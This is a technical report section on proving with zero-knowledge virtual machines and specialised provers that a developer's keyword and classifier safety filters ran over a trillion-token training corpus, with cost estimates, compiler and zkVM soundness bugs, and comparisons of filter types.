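Neither system is ready for a secret filter. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a secret model's weights. A filter needs one proof per document or batch, so it would soon pass that number. FlashProve hides the weights, but its commitment to them lasts for at most 688,127 batches, or about 17 billion tokens at 24 full passages per batch. The developer would then have to commit again and show that the classifier had not changed. The developer would also have to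 hide the documents, whereas FlashProve's users know their own prompts.

A third claim, from the start-up Attestable, is harder to assess. In August 2026 the company announced that it had solved practical zero-knowledge proofs. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* compares Attestable's announcements with its technical post. The post reports 53 tokens per second for one sequence of 16K tokens and 77 for four sequences of 4K, using Gemma 4 31B on one H100. Attestable converts the matrix products to 8-bit integers and says that it proves the remaining operations in floating point. But the post gives no proving time, names no proof system and contains no soundness analysis. Outsiders cannot confirm that the proofs are zero-knowledge, or even that the figures refer to proving rather than serving the model.

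Xia and colleagues list the 53 tokens per second as a proving rate, and Sable's results make that plausible. Sable proves 41 tokens per second for one sequence of 16,384 tokens and 65 for four of 4,096, so both systems are about 50% faster with the shorter sequences. A GPU that was only generating text would usually speed up more when handling four requests at once. This evidence is circumstantial, though, and whether the figure is a proving rate remains uncertain until Attestable publishes more.

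| System | Model | GPU | Tokens per GPU-second | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | A100 | 2.6 | yes |
| DeepProve, as timed by Xia and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270 million | A100 | 0.8 | described as such |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 16 billion active | H100 | 111 in batches of 24 | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 41 to 65 | no |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | H100 | 53 to 77, if these are proving rates | described as such |

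The table is only a rough guide because the GPUs differ. DeepProve's row is an outlier because its GPU version was only slightly faster than a CPU in these tests. The published rates for DeepProve, zkGPT, zkComposer and ZKTorch do not belong in the table because they all come from CPUs.

Proving a filter a hundred times smaller than Qwen2.5-32B would probably be less than a hundred times faster than Sable's rate, because zkLLM's proving time fell by a much smaller factor than model size did.

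### Where the time goes

Xia and colleagues also measured what provers spend their time on. The developer first generates the witness, which here consists mostly of the model's intermediate values. It then commits to those values and later "opens" the commitments at random points. Sumchecks and lookups take up most of the remaining time.

None of these steps takes the most time in every case. For zkLLM with 1,024 tokens, openings took the most, at 36% of the time. With 2,048 tokens, they fell to 26% and witness generation rose to 44%. In a test of ZKTorch on part of a network, commitments took 56% of the time. In Expander, sumchecks took 80 to 85%.

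Moving data between devices took at most 8% of the time wherever Xia and colleagues measured it, but some proofs did not fit in the card's memory. DeepProve failed on a 40 GB card with the 270-million-parameter model and needed an 80 GB one. It also used 260 GB of ordinary memory at 1,024 tokens. Lookups used no more than 5% of the card's memory bandwidth, because threads spent much of their time waiting for each other.

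Some of the work is the same however long the document is. In proofs of fine-tuning for a 7-billion-parameter model, opening the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds at every length from 64 to 2,048 tokens. Short inputs therefore take more proving time per token. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that DeepProve took 104 seconds to prove just 16 tokens of GPT-2 on 32 threads, or 9 tokens a minute. Increasing the input from 4 tokens to 32 multiplied the time by only 1.8.

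Batching spreads this fixed work over more text. According to *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different way of checking inference, FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds for a single 1,024-token prompt, or 17 tokens per second, and is more than six times faster in batches of 24. So a developer that splits its documents into short passages to reduce attention computation should still prove many passages together.

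### What better hardware could gain

GPUs do most of their AI work in tensor cores, units built for multiplying small matrices, but provers have mostly left them idle. In *TensorZKP*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote parts of a proof as matrix products so that tensor cores could run them. Xia and colleagues report a resulting speed-up of 36 times over ordinary GPU code. Gains of several hundred times over a CPU have been reported for some specialised chip designs.

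Little of this evidence comes from language models. Of the 20 accelerators that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three have reported tests on machine learning, all with the kind of network used for images. None is designed specifically around lookups.

Speeding up one component also speeds up only its share of the work. A GPU system called Chimera made sumcheck eight times faster but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. For zkLLM at 2,048 tokens, the whole proof would be about a third faster if openings took no time, and 1.8 times faster if witness generation took no time. Ordinary software tuning can also make little difference. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM's code, which cut proving time from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

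Witness generation may be the easiest step to speed up when proving a filter. If the classifier already runs in integers small enough for the proof system, a GPU can produce the intermediate values at close to its normal speed. New chips are a riskier investment, because within a few years provers have moved from 256-bit fields to much smaller ones and from elliptic curves towards hashes. A chip designed for one generation of proofs could be obsolete before it ships, so Xia and colleagues favour programmable designs and the AI chips that developers already own.

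## Proving ordinary preprocessing code with zero-knowledge virtual machines

Much of data preparation uses ordinary code, with no neural network. This code extracts text from web pages, converts different encodings of the same character to one form (Unicode normalisation), removes duplicates, searches for forbidden keywords and cuts the text into tokens. It is full of loops and branches, and provers built for transformers, such as zkLLM, cannot handle it. Engineers could write a circuit by hand for each step, but they would have to rewrite the circuit whenever the code changed.

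A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, replaces all these circuits with one circuit for a simple processor, which can check any program compiled for that processor. RISC Zero, SP1 and Jolt, three of the most widely used, all run RISC-V, an open instruction set that standard compilers support. Developers can therefore write their programs in an ordinary language, usually Rust. Not every zkVM hides its inputs (Wei, Borisov and colleagues, *Prezta*, 2026), so a developer with a secret corpus has to choose one that does.

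### A keyword filter inside a zkVM

The following filter, in simplified code, removes every document that contains two or more matches with a blocklist:

```
for doc in documents:
    raw.add(hash(doc))
    state, hits = 0, 0
    for byte in doc:
        state = table[state][byte]
        if state in matches:
            hits += 1
    if hits < 2:
        retained.add(hash(doc))
publish(raw.root(), retained.root())
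```

The table is an automaton built from the blocklist. The state records how much of a keyword the program has just read. If the list contains "ricin", state 3 means the last three letters were "ric". An "i" then leads to state 4, and an "n" from there leads to state 5, which is a match. The program publishes only the Merkle roots of the raw and retained corpora.

The developer first compiles the program to RISC-V instructions and publishes a hash of the resulting binary, which identifies the program being proved. Next, an emulator runs the binary on the secret documents and records every step in an execution trace. With the program in state 3 and an "i" (byte 105) coming up, the fifth line of the filter produces a trace like this:

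| Instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| Load the next byte | 105 |
| Multiply the state by 256, the length of a table row | 768 |
| Add the byte | 873 |
| Load table entry 873 | 4 |

The developer must then prove that every row follows the rules of RISC-V. Even addition takes some care. RISC-V numbers have 32 or 64 bits, but the field that SP1 has used contains only 15 × 2²⁷ + 1 elements, or about 2 billion, according to *zkVM exploration*. A 32-bit number can be twice as large as that, so the circuit splits numbers into bytes and adds them one byte at a time, as in school arithmetic. For each pair of bytes a and b, it requires

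a + b = c + 256 × carry

where the carry is 0 or 1 and a lookup shows that c lies between 0 and 255. For 200 + 100, c is 44 and the carry is 1. Without the lookup, a dishonest developer could claim that c is 300 and the carry is 0.

Memory needs a separate check, because the developer could otherwise claim that entry 873 contains 0, erasing the record that the program had read "ric". The proof therefore has to show that each read returns the value last written to that address. *ZK-Tracer* (Cui, Wen et al., 2026) describes how RISC Zero and SP1 do this. They keep separate tables for instructions, arithmetic and memory, and each access "sends" a record that another table must "receive". A sum of fractions, like the one in zkLLM's lookup argument, shows that the sent and received records match. Jolt relies more heavily on lookups and combines them with sumcheck.

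A long trace does not fit on one GPU, so the zkVM cuts it into segments and proves each one separately. Each segment must start with the registers and memory that the previous one ended with. The zkVM then combines the segment proofs by recursion. Checking a proof is a computation, so the developer can produce one proof that two others passed the check. The proofs are merged in pairs, and the results are merged again, until a single short proof covers the whole run.

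Splitting and merging also take some time. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (Gassmann, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2025) reports that a compiler change raised the number of segments in a text-matching program from 16 to 20, and that SP1 took 27% longer to prove the program.

### What a billion cycles cost

People measure zkVM programs in cycles. Most RISC-V instructions take one cycle. Gassmann and colleagues found that proving time rises almost linearly with cycle count when the same program is compiled in different ways.

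Most of the recent speed figures come from Ethereum, whose developers want to prove each block of transactions within the 12 seconds before the next one. The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving* reports that a GPU cluster proved one block in 10.8 seconds and that blocks take over 600 million cycles. Succinct, the company behind SP1, later reported needing far less hardware in *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs*. If those blocks also took about 600 million cycles, each GPU proved at least 3 million cycles per second. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) gives slower results from rented cloud machines, including 550 million cycles in 600 seconds, or 0.9 million per second.

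Neither source gives a price per cycle, so this estimate assumes $1 per GPU-hour. A billion cycles would then cost about 9 cents at the faster rate and 30 cents at the slower one, if the slower rate came from a single GPU.

A processor core executes roughly 3 billion simple instructions per second, so a GPU takes about 1,000 to 3,000 times as long to prove a program as a core takes to run it. The difference in cost is larger because a GPU is much more expensive to rent. If a core costs 4 cents an hour, proving a program costs about 25,000 to 80,000 times as much as running it. Cui and colleagues put the slowdown much higher, at hundreds of thousands to millions of times, though their tests used an early version of SP1 on a CPU.

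### A blocklist over one gigabyte

These rates are enough for a rough estimate of what it costs to prove the ten-line filter. Suppose that the blocklist has several thousand terms, like the one in Deep Ignorance, a 2025 experiment in filtering training data, and that the text is one gigabyte, or a billion bytes. The cycle counts below are assumptions:

| Work | Cycles per byte |
|---|---|
| Moving through the automaton, including loop bookkeeping | 10 |
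| Reading the text into memory | 2 |
| Hashing the documents | 3 |
| Total | 15 |

The second row is partly based on a measurement. RISC Zero takes about 1,130 cycles to bring a kilobyte of memory into use, or roughly one cycle per byte.

The filter would then take 15 billion cycles to process the gigabyte. Proving it would take 1.3 to 4.5 GPU-hours and cost $1.30 to $4.50. A single processor core could run the same filter in about five seconds.

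The estimate depends on efficient code. If the filter calls a standard text-matching library, the zkVM also has to prove the library's work of parsing the patterns and building the automaton. Wei and colleagues avoided this in a program that decides who may operate industrial equipment. They built the automaton in advance and stored the finished table in the binary. Together with faster signature checks and simpler parsing, this cut proving time from about 20 minutes to under 30 seconds.

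The verifier must be able to check that the table is correct. If the blocklist is public, the verifier can rebuild the table itself. If the blocklist is secret, the developer can commit to it and prove once that the table was built from it correctly.

Compilers can also waste cycles, because they optimise for ordinary processors. Division is slow on these processors, so compilers often replace it with a series of faster instructions. Gassmann and colleagues found that this made one program 3.5 times faster on an ordinary processor but 40% slower to prove in RISC Zero, where all the instructions take about equally long to prove. Even so, the standard optimisation settings cut proving time by about half on average.

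Other preprocessing steps would probably take more computation to prove per byte than keyword matching. Extracting text from a web page means parsing its markup, and many tokenisers build their tokens by repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces of text. Nobody seems to have published proving times for either on a pretraining corpus. The tokeniser matters for safety because the same text can usually be split into tokens in several ways. If the proof showed only that the tokens spell out the document, a dishonest developer could pick an unusual split that lowered the classifier's score. The proof therefore has to show that the tokeniser's own rules produced the tokens.

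### Precompiles and the problem with neural networks

zkVM designers build separate circuits, called precompiles, for some common operations that take a lot of computation to prove. The program calls a precompile as if it were a single instruction, and the result goes back into the ordinary trace. A SHA-256 precompile, for example, replaces the thousands of RISC-V instructions needed to hash a short input.

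Hashing is the least certain part of the blocklist estimate. PSE, an Ethereum research group, reports that Binius, a proof system well suited to SHA-256, takes 103 milliseconds to prove the hash of a 2,048-byte input. At that rate, a gigabyte would take 14 hours. A developer could avoid much of that time by committing to its corpus with a hash function designed for proofs, such as Poseidon. In another system that PSE tested, Poseidon needed about a thousandth as much memory as SHA-256.

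A zkVM could in principle run a neural classifier, but proving it one instruction at a time would be very inefficient. Each multiplication in a matrix product takes at least five instructions, because the program must load a weight, load an input, multiply them, add the result to a running total and move to the next pair. Each instruction adds entries to several trace tables. Running the smallest model in zkLLM's tests, with 125 million parameters, on 2,048 tokens takes roughly 250 billion multiplications, or about 1.3 trillion cycles. A GPU proving 3 million cycles per second would need almost five days. zkLLM took 74 seconds, because sumcheck verifies a whole matrix product without proving each multiplication separately.

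Floating-point arithmetic adds further overhead because RISC Zero and SP1 have no instructions for it, and software has to emulate each operation with many integer ones. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose floating-point precompiles to avoid this emulation.

It makes sense to split the work between two proof systems. A zkVM can prove the text processing and the keyword filter, and a specialised prover can handle the neural classifier. Shared commitments can link the two proofs.

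### Specialised proofs of string matching

A developer could also use a specialised prover for the blocklist. *Reef* (Angel, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2024) proves whether a secret document matches a public pattern. The prover first searches the document with ordinary software and then proves only that the answer is correct, as zkGPT does with square roots.

Reef can also skip irrelevant text. To prove that a document contains an "a" followed later by a "b", it checks those two letters and ignores everything else. Angel and colleagues proved facts about a DNA sequence of 32 million characters in under 30 seconds, because the patterns specified which positions mattered. Reef also builds its proof in small steps and combines them by recursion, so even the largest experiment needed only 5.1 GB of memory.

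For a blocklist, skipping helps mainly with the documents that the filter removes. The developer can prove that a document contains forbidden terms by checking only the text where they appear, without revealing where that is. To prove that a document contains none, the developer has to account for every character, since a keyword could start anywhere. A hazard filter normally keeps most of its input, so Reef would have to read most of the corpus.

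A larger blocklist can also increase the work of proving. In some older methods, the number of constraints grows with the document's length multiplied by the number of states in the automaton. A list of several thousand terms might need 50,000 states, which would mean about 50 trillion units of work for a gigabyte of text. *Efficient Zero Knowledge for Regular Language* (Raymond, Evers and colleagues, 2024) uses an Aho-Corasick automaton, which searches for many fixed keywords at once. According to Angel and colleagues, the work in that approach grows with the document's length plus the number of states. The 50,000 states would then add almost nothing to the work for a gigabyte, which is a billion characters.

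Newer work has continued to speed up proving. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification*, from 2026, reports proving times two to six times shorter than those of earlier automaton-based methods. But its system is designed for emails, which are far smaller than a training corpus.

Once the table is ready, a specialised prover and a zkVM process each character in much the same way, by looking up the next state. The specialised prover should be cheaper because it does not have to prove the surrounding instructions. None of these papers tests a large blocklist on pretraining text, so the size of the saving is unknown. At a few dollars per gigabyte, the saving may not justify a specialised prover. The zkVM program also counts the matches, hashes the documents and builds the Merkle trees, and a developer can change the rule from two matches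 to three by editing one line.

### Why deduplication is harder

A keyword filter checks each document separately, but deduplication removes repeated documents, so whether it keeps a document depends on what else is in the corpus.

Finding exact duplicates is still manageable. The developer hashes every document, sorts the hashes and proves that the sorted list contains the same hashes as the original. Sorting puts duplicates next to each other, so the program only has to compare neighbours. The usual alternative, a large table in memory, suits a zkVM less well. Each lookup jumps to a different part of the table, which takes about 1,130 cycles at RISC Zero's rates. The hashes of a billion documents would also take up 32 GB, while a 32-bit processor can address only 4 GB.

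Near-duplicates, such as two copies of an article with different advertisements, are much harder. A billion documents form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, far too many to compare. Developers instead compute a short fingerprint of each document, often with a method called MinHash, and compare only documents whose fingerprints partly agree. The developer can prove each fingerprint separately, though computing one may require a hundred or more hash functions. It must then prove that it grouped the fingerprints correctly across the whole corpus and kept the right document from each group.

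MinHash also depends on random choices, but a zkVM program has to give the same result every time. *PAC to the Future* (Repetto, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) solves a similar problem in using RISC Zero to prove data analysis with random noise. The program takes a random seed as an input and calculates the noise from it. For deduplication, the developer should not be free to choose the seed after seeing the corpus, since it could try seeds until it got the groups it wanted.

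A developer can avoid proving deduplication. If it removes duplicates first and then commits to what is left as the raw corpus, the filter statement applies unchanged. It could also remove them after filtering and prove only that every remaining document came from the retained corpus, since removing more documents cannot reintroduce a dangerous one. This second approach works only if deduplication removes whole documents. Some methods cut repeated passages out of documents, which changes the text, so they should run before the filter.

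### Faults in compilers and zkVMs

A zkVM proof shows that a particular binary ran correctly, but not that the binary matches its source code. If the compiler introduces an error, the verifier can read correct source code for a filter and then accept a valid proof for a binary that behaves differently.

Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026), in *Proving the Wrong Program*, tested 88 known compiler bugs, of which 48 led to wrong outputs on SP1 and 46 on Jolt. Existing programs seem to be safe from accidental miscompilation. Tan and colleagues compiled 13 of them with faulty and corrected compilers. Of the 552 pairs of binaries they could build, 447 were identical, and the rest behaved the same in every test. Deliberate attacks are a more serious concern. For about $40 per project, an AI agent wrote harmless-looking changes that triggered a known bug in 11 of 20 projects. Most of these only made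 the program fail, but four produced a wrong output.

In that study, the attacker had to persuade a project to accept its code. A developer proving its own filter writes the whole program and usually chooses the compiler, so a dishonest developer would have a much easier time. The verifier should therefore build the binary itself, with a compiler it chose, and accept proofs only for that binary.

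Tan and colleagues recommend that zkVM projects track known compiler bugs and add the fixes to the versions they ship. They also suggest building each program with several compilers and investigating any differences. Another option is translation validation, which checks that a particular binary matches its source. This is easier than proving a whole compiler correct and would suit a filter that changes rarely.

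The zkVM itself can also contain bugs. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, tested six zkVMs, including RISC Zero, SP1 and Jolt, by generating unusual programs and tampering with their traces. They found 14 new bugs across four of the six. Some made the zkVM crash or give a wrong answer. Others left the constraints too loose, which is more dangerous because a verifier would accept a proof of behavior that RISC-V does not allow. Three systems had independently broken the same basic rule of the instruction set.

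Developers have fixed all 14 bugs, but there are probably more, since Wen and colleagues' method found only 25 of the 37 known bugs they tested it on. Gassmann and colleagues found another serious bug by accident while testing compiler settings. SP1 could stop partway through a program and still produce a proof that passed verification. Succinct has since fixed the bug.

These bugs weaken soundness, which depends on the constraints being correct. The Ethereum Foundation is funding work to verify zkVMs mathematically, which would remove many errors in the constraints but would not fix errors in the compiler.

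A developer could also prove the same filter in two unrelated zkVMs, so that cheating would require a usable bug in each. The second proof would be affordable, at a few dollars per gigabyte. This would help little against compiler bugs, because nearly all of those that affected SP1 also affected Jolt. The developer should also keep the raw corpus after training, so that it can produce a new proof if someone later finds a bug in the software used for the old one.

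## Proving the Deep Ignorance filter over a trillion-token corpus

A cost estimate needs a specific filter, and few are public. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 blog post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, noted that some companies reported filtering their training data for safety, but none described how they did it or how much text they removed. The best-documented public filter is EleutherAI's own. In the paper of the same name, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it to remove text related to biological weapons, and they published the code, models and compute figures.

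### The pipeline

A keyword search checks every document and sends those with two or more terms from a 6,178-term blocklist to a neural classifier. A language model extracted the terms from 15,231 scientific papers on sensitive biology. The terms include "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics", so many harmless documents contain two of them. The search sent the classifier 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining set and 9.36% of those in the smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training.

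The classifier is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, which has about 395 million parameters and reads up to 8,192 tokens at once. It estimates the probability that each document is dangerous, and the filter removes any document that scores above 0.0105. This very cautious threshold removed about 5% of the documents in the smaller set, while a threshold of 0.5 removed 2%.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested a stricter filter that skips the classifier and removes everything the keyword search catches. It worked about as well, and its proof would not involve a neural network.

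Running the classifier over the escalated part of 550 billion tokens took about 7.7 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, a quarter of a percent of what it took to train one 6.9-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text. The published figure for the whole pipeline is higher, at 0.83%, because it includes building the classifier. The proof doesn't have to repeat that work, since it takes the finished classifier as given.

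The filter took more GPU time, relative to training, than its FLOP count would imply. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours, while a training run took 15,632. The filter's GPUs averaged little more than 1% of the training runs' speed, so they were probably idle or used inefficiently for most of that time. At the same rate, filtering a trillion tokens would take about 5,200 GPU-hours.

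### From single documents to one proof

The main pretraining set has 410 million documents averaging 1,220 tokens each. A trillion tokens of similar text would be about 820 million documents, or 4 terabytes at four bytes per token. The keyword search would escalate about 69 million of those documents.

Nobody has published a proof design for this filter, but the tools in the previous sections fit together fairly naturally:

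1. The developer commits to the blocklist, the tokeniser, the classifier and the threshold. It hashes each document together with its length and a secret random number, puts the hashes in a Merkle tree with room for 2³⁰ leaves, and publishes the root and the number of documents.
2. It divides the tree into blocks of 1,024 neighbouring leaves, which gives about 800,000 separate jobs. In each job, a zkVM program reads the documents, recomputes the block's hash and counts the blocklist terms in every document.
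3. The same program splits the escalated documents, about 86 per block, into tokens and passages, and commits to the passages.
4. A specialised prover shows how the committed classifier scored each of those passages.
5. The zkVM program builds the matching block of the retained tree. It copies the hash of every document that passed into the same position and puts a "removed" marker in the other positions.
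6. Recursion merges neighbouring blocks, two at a time, until one proof covers both trees.

The eight-document corpus from the start of the report shows how this prevents skipping. The filter removes d₃ and d₆. Suppose one job covers positions 1 to 4 and another covers 5 to 8. Each job outputs its range of positions, the hash of its raw block, the hash of its retained block and two counts, here four documents read and three kept. The merging step checks that the second range starts right after the first ends. It then hashes the two raw-block hashes together, does the same for the retained-block hashes, and adds up the counts. The final proof shows that the program read eight documents and kept six, and includes both roots.

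If the developer left out the second job, the count would be four and the raw root would not match the published one. Running the first job twice would fail because the ranges would overlap. The developer also could not add a document, because the program writes to a position in the retained tree only after reading the same position in the raw tree.

Keeping the positions fixed leaves gaps in the retained tree that the training software has to skip. Closing the gaps would make the tree tidier, but each job would then have to prove where its first retained document belongs, which depends on how many documents all the earlier jobs kept. The markers should contain secret random numbers, because otherwise anyone who later saw part of the tree could tell which documents the filter had removed.

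An escalated document also needs a score before it can pass. If the score is missing, the program should treat the document as removed, so that the developer gains nothing by withholding a score. A developer making only the weaker claim that nothing dangerous got through can then skip the scores of the documents it removes, which were slightly more than half of the escalated documents in the smaller set.

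Writing the program would force some decisions that the paper leaves open. Deep Ignorance describes a search for "two or more" terms, but its next sentence says that documents without "more than two" need no further action. It is also unclear whether a repeated term counts more than once. These details hardly matter in an experiment, but a proof requires one exact rule.

### Long documents, padding and hashing

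O'Brien and colleagues cut any document longer than the classifier's 8,192-token window into chunks, and remove the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. The proof must fix where the cuts fall, or a dishonest developer could try different cuts until every chunk passed. It must also show that the chunks add up to the full length recorded in the document's leaf, so that the developer can't leave out a passage. Proving that a document should be removed takes less work than proving that it should be kept, because one chunk above the threshold is enough.

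Shorter chunks would take less computation to prove, but they would change the filter. O'Brien and colleagues found that ModernBERT beat two older classifiers and thought its long context window was the likely reason. A developer that wants 512-token passages should therefore retrain the classifier on passages of that length and measure its errors again.

Most documents are instead too short to fill the prover's tables. Provers generally pad each table to a power of two, so a document of 1,220 tokens takes up 2,048 rows, 40% of them empty. In *zkLLMPoT*, padding adds no work when committing to a table, because the prover can skip the zeros, but it can still add work in the other steps. The developer can reduce the waste by packing several short documents into one table. The proof then has to show that attention never compares tokens from different documents. It must also show that attention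 never compares a document's tokens with the padding, because otherwise a developer could fill the empty rows with innocent text that lowered the score.

Outside a proof, one processor core can hash the 4-terabyte corpus in about an hour. Inside a proof, the compute needed depends on the hash function, and nobody has measured it on a corpus like this. The earlier estimate for the keyword filter allowed three zkVM cycles per byte, which comes to 12 trillion cycles here, or 1,100 to 3,700 GPU-hours. At the speed PSE measured for proving SHA-256 with Binius, proving the hashes would take about 56,000 machine-hours. The internal nodes of both trees add only about 100 gigabytes of hashing.

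### What a trillion tokens would cost

The estimates below assume $2 per hour for a data-centre GPU, twice the price used earlier for zkVMs, and $1 per hour for a CPU server.

At 15 cycles per byte, the whole zkVM part of the proof, including the hashing, takes 60 trillion cycles. That is 5,600 to 18,500 GPU-hours, or $11,000 to $37,000. The real blocklist could increase this, because each state of its automaton has a table row of about a kilobyte that the zkVM has to reload in each segment. If ordinary text passes through thousands of different states, the number of cycles could double or triple. Tokenising the escalated documents would add more.

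The classifier costs far more to prove. *zkLLMPoT* gives a time of 15.7 seconds for 512 tokens and a model with 125 million parameters. A trillion tokens make 1.95 billion passages of that length, so scoring all of them would take

1.95 billion × 15.7 seconds ≈ 8.5 million GPU-hours

The keyword search cuts this to about 720,000 GPU-hours, since it escalates only 8.42% of the documents for scoring. But ModernBERT-Large, with 395 million parameters, is about three times as large as the model in that calculation. In *zkLLMPoT*, proving time grew by a factor of 8.3 when the number of parameters grew by a factor of 104. If the growth is smooth, ModernBERT-Large would take about 27 seconds per passage, or 1.2 million GPU-hours for the escalated documents.

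| Proving rate | Whole corpus | Escalated documents only |
|---|---|---|
| *zkLLMPoT*, 125 million parameters | 8.5 million GPU-hours, $17 million | 720,000 GPU-hours, $1.4 million |
| *zkLLMPoT*, scaled to 395 million | 14 million GPU-hours, $29 million | 1.2 million GPU-hours, $2.4 million |
| DeepProve, GPT-2 | 96 million machine-hours, $96 million | 8.1 million machine-hours, $8.1 million |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 2.5 million GPU-hours, $5 million | 210,000 GPU-hours, $420,000 |

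The DeepProve row uses the best single-machine rate that Gailly and colleagues report, 174 tokens a minute. Their code page lists only 67 tokens a minute for 512-token inputs on a 24-core server, and using that rate would multiply the cost by 2.6. The row's rate is also for GPT-2, which is only a third of the classifier's size.

The FlashProve row errs in the other direction, because it uses the rate for a model that uses about 40 times as many parameters per token as the classifier. A prover built for ModernBERT should be faster, though nobody has built one. FlashProve would also have to hide the documents. The 84 billion escalated tokens would require five commitments to the weights under Anthropic's limit on each commitment.

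All these speeds come from decoder models, which generate text. ModernBERT is an encoder, in which each token can use the words after it as well as those before. The two types use mostly the same operations, so the speeds are a reasonable guide, but ModernBERT takes somewhat less work because most of its layers compare only nearby tokens.

The *zkLLMPoT* rate, a sum of benchmarks for separate operations, has further problems. The inputs were synthetic, and some of the times are interpolated. The rate leaves out commitment time, although a filter would have to commit to new intermediate values for every passage. The benchmarks also ran on a GPU that nobody else was using, and the same work sometimes took up to 70 times as long on shared GPUs.

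The length of the escalated documents is also uncertain. The 8.42% is a share of documents, and longer documents are more likely to contain two blocklist terms. If escalated documents are on average twice as long as the rest, the figures in the right-hand column of the table roughly double.

### Compared with filtering and training

Running the filter on a trillion tokens as inefficiently as in the original experiment would cost about $10,000, so a $2.4 million proof would cost about 230 times as much as the filtering. But a well-optimised classifier should need only about 70 GPU-hours, or $140, which would raise the ratio to about 17,000. The dollar cost of the proof is therefore more informative than the ratio.

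Pogorelec reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. At that overhead, proving the classifier's $140 of work would cost roughly $10,000 to $13,000. A small model probably cannot reach that ratio, because some of the work in each proof is fixed, but it seems the cost could still fall well below $420,000.

Training a larger model on the filtered text takes more computation, while proving the filter takes the same amount regardless of model size. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in the experiment would take about 28,000 GPU-hours to train per trillion tokens. At 1.2 million GPU-hours, the proof would take more than 40 times as much computation as the training, which no developer would accept. At the same training efficiency, the proof and the training would take equal GPU-hours for a model that uses about 290 billion parameters per token. At FlashProve's rate, they would be equal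 at about 50 billion.

Frontier developers rarely publish their costs, so suppose that a training run costs $500 million and uses 50 trillion tokens, or $10 million per trillion. Proving the filter would then add:

- about 24%, or $121 million, at the scaled *zkLLMPoT* rate
- about 4%, or $21 million, at FlashProve's rate
- 0.1 to 0.4%, or $0.6 million to $1.9 million, for the keyword search alone.

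The first two figures cover only the classifier. A developer that wants a proof that takes little compute today should consider the keyword-only filter, although this would discard about 8% of the developer's documents, most of them probably harmless.

### Spreading the work over many machines

The jobs hardly depend on each other. The developer runs the ordinary filter first, so it knows every score and hash before it starts proving. Each machine then needs only the committed rules and about 5 megabytes of text. At the slower GPU rate, one job takes about 1.5 GPU-hours for the classifier and 25 to 83 seconds for the zkVM program. If a machine fails, the developer repeats only that job. With 10,000 GPUs, all the jobs would take about five days.

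Only the merging has to happen in order, and 800,000 blocks need 20 rounds of it. If each merge took ten seconds, which is a guess, the merges would use about 2,200 GPU-hours in total and add a little over three minutes after the last job finishes. The proof need not delay the model, because the developer can start training as soon as the ordinary filter has finished and produce the proof in the meantime.

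Merging the classifier's proofs is the least tested part of this design. The developer has to prove that it checked each one, and neither *zkLLMPoT* nor DeepProve was designed mainly for that. Without merging, the verifier would have to download all the proofs. FlashProve produces a proof of about 19 MB for every 24 passages of 1,024 tokens, so 84 billion tokens would need 3.4 million proofs totaling 65 terabytes. A government could store that much, but the result would no longer be a short proof that anyone can check.

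No one appears to have proved a corpus filter at even a thousandth of this scale, which would be a billion tokens or about 820,000 documents. The largest comparable effort is commercial. Lagrange Labs (2026) reported in a press release that DeepProve had generated more than 12 million proofs in a year, including proofs for a public demonstration in which over 500,000 people generated 3.7 million model outputs. That is far more runs than a billion-token test would need for its roughly 69,000 escalated documents. But the proofs are separate, and none shows that a program read every document in a committed collection.

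In a billion-token test, proving the classifier would take about 1,200 GPU-hours at the scaled *zkLLMPoT* rate, or $2,400, and proving the keyword search would cost less than $40. Most of the expense would be paying engineers to build the prover for ModernBERT and connect it to the zkVM.

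## Better filters and what they add to the cost of proof

Proving that a keyword search ran over a trillion tokens would cost roughly $11,000 to $37,000, while proving that a neural classifier scored all of them would cost millions. A developer will prefer to prove the keyword search, so it matters how much worse the cheap filters are. On the available evidence, they suppress dangerous knowledge about as well as the expensive ones but throw away much more harmless text.

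A filter's recall is the share of dangerous documents that it catches, and its precision is the share of flagged documents that are dangerous. F1 combines the two into one score, which reaches 1 only for a perfect filter.

### Four filters in order of proving cost

A long keyword list can have very high recall. O'Brien and colleagues measured 98% for the Deep Ignorance blocklist, with a precision of 58% on a test set built from scientific papers and 44% after they added web pages. But those web pages came from documents the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not have missed any of them. Its recall on ordinary web text is therefore unknown, and its precision there is much lower than 44%. A language model judged only about 11% of the roughly 75,000 flagged web pages to be dangerous.

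A linear n-gram classifier, such as the widely used fastText, in effect gives a learned number to every word and every pair of neighbouring words, and averages these numbers over the document. To prove that a document with n words and pairs stayed below the threshold t, the developer shows that

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ < t × n

This needs no exponential and no division, so a zkVM could handle it. If its table of numbers is small and it adds 10 cycles per byte to the keyword search's 15, a trillion tokens would cost $19,000 to $62,000. fastText's standard table has 2 million entries, and if most lookups had to load a new part of it, the cost could reach $300,000 to $1 million. Nobody seems to have measured either case.

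A small neural classifier is much more expensive. The scaled estimate for scoring every document with ModernBERT-Large was $29 million. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026), which filtered a web corpus down to elementary-school material, put ModernBERT's running cost at 50 times that of fastText. Proving ModernBERT would cost roughly 500 to 1,500 times as much as proving fastText, if fastText's table is small.

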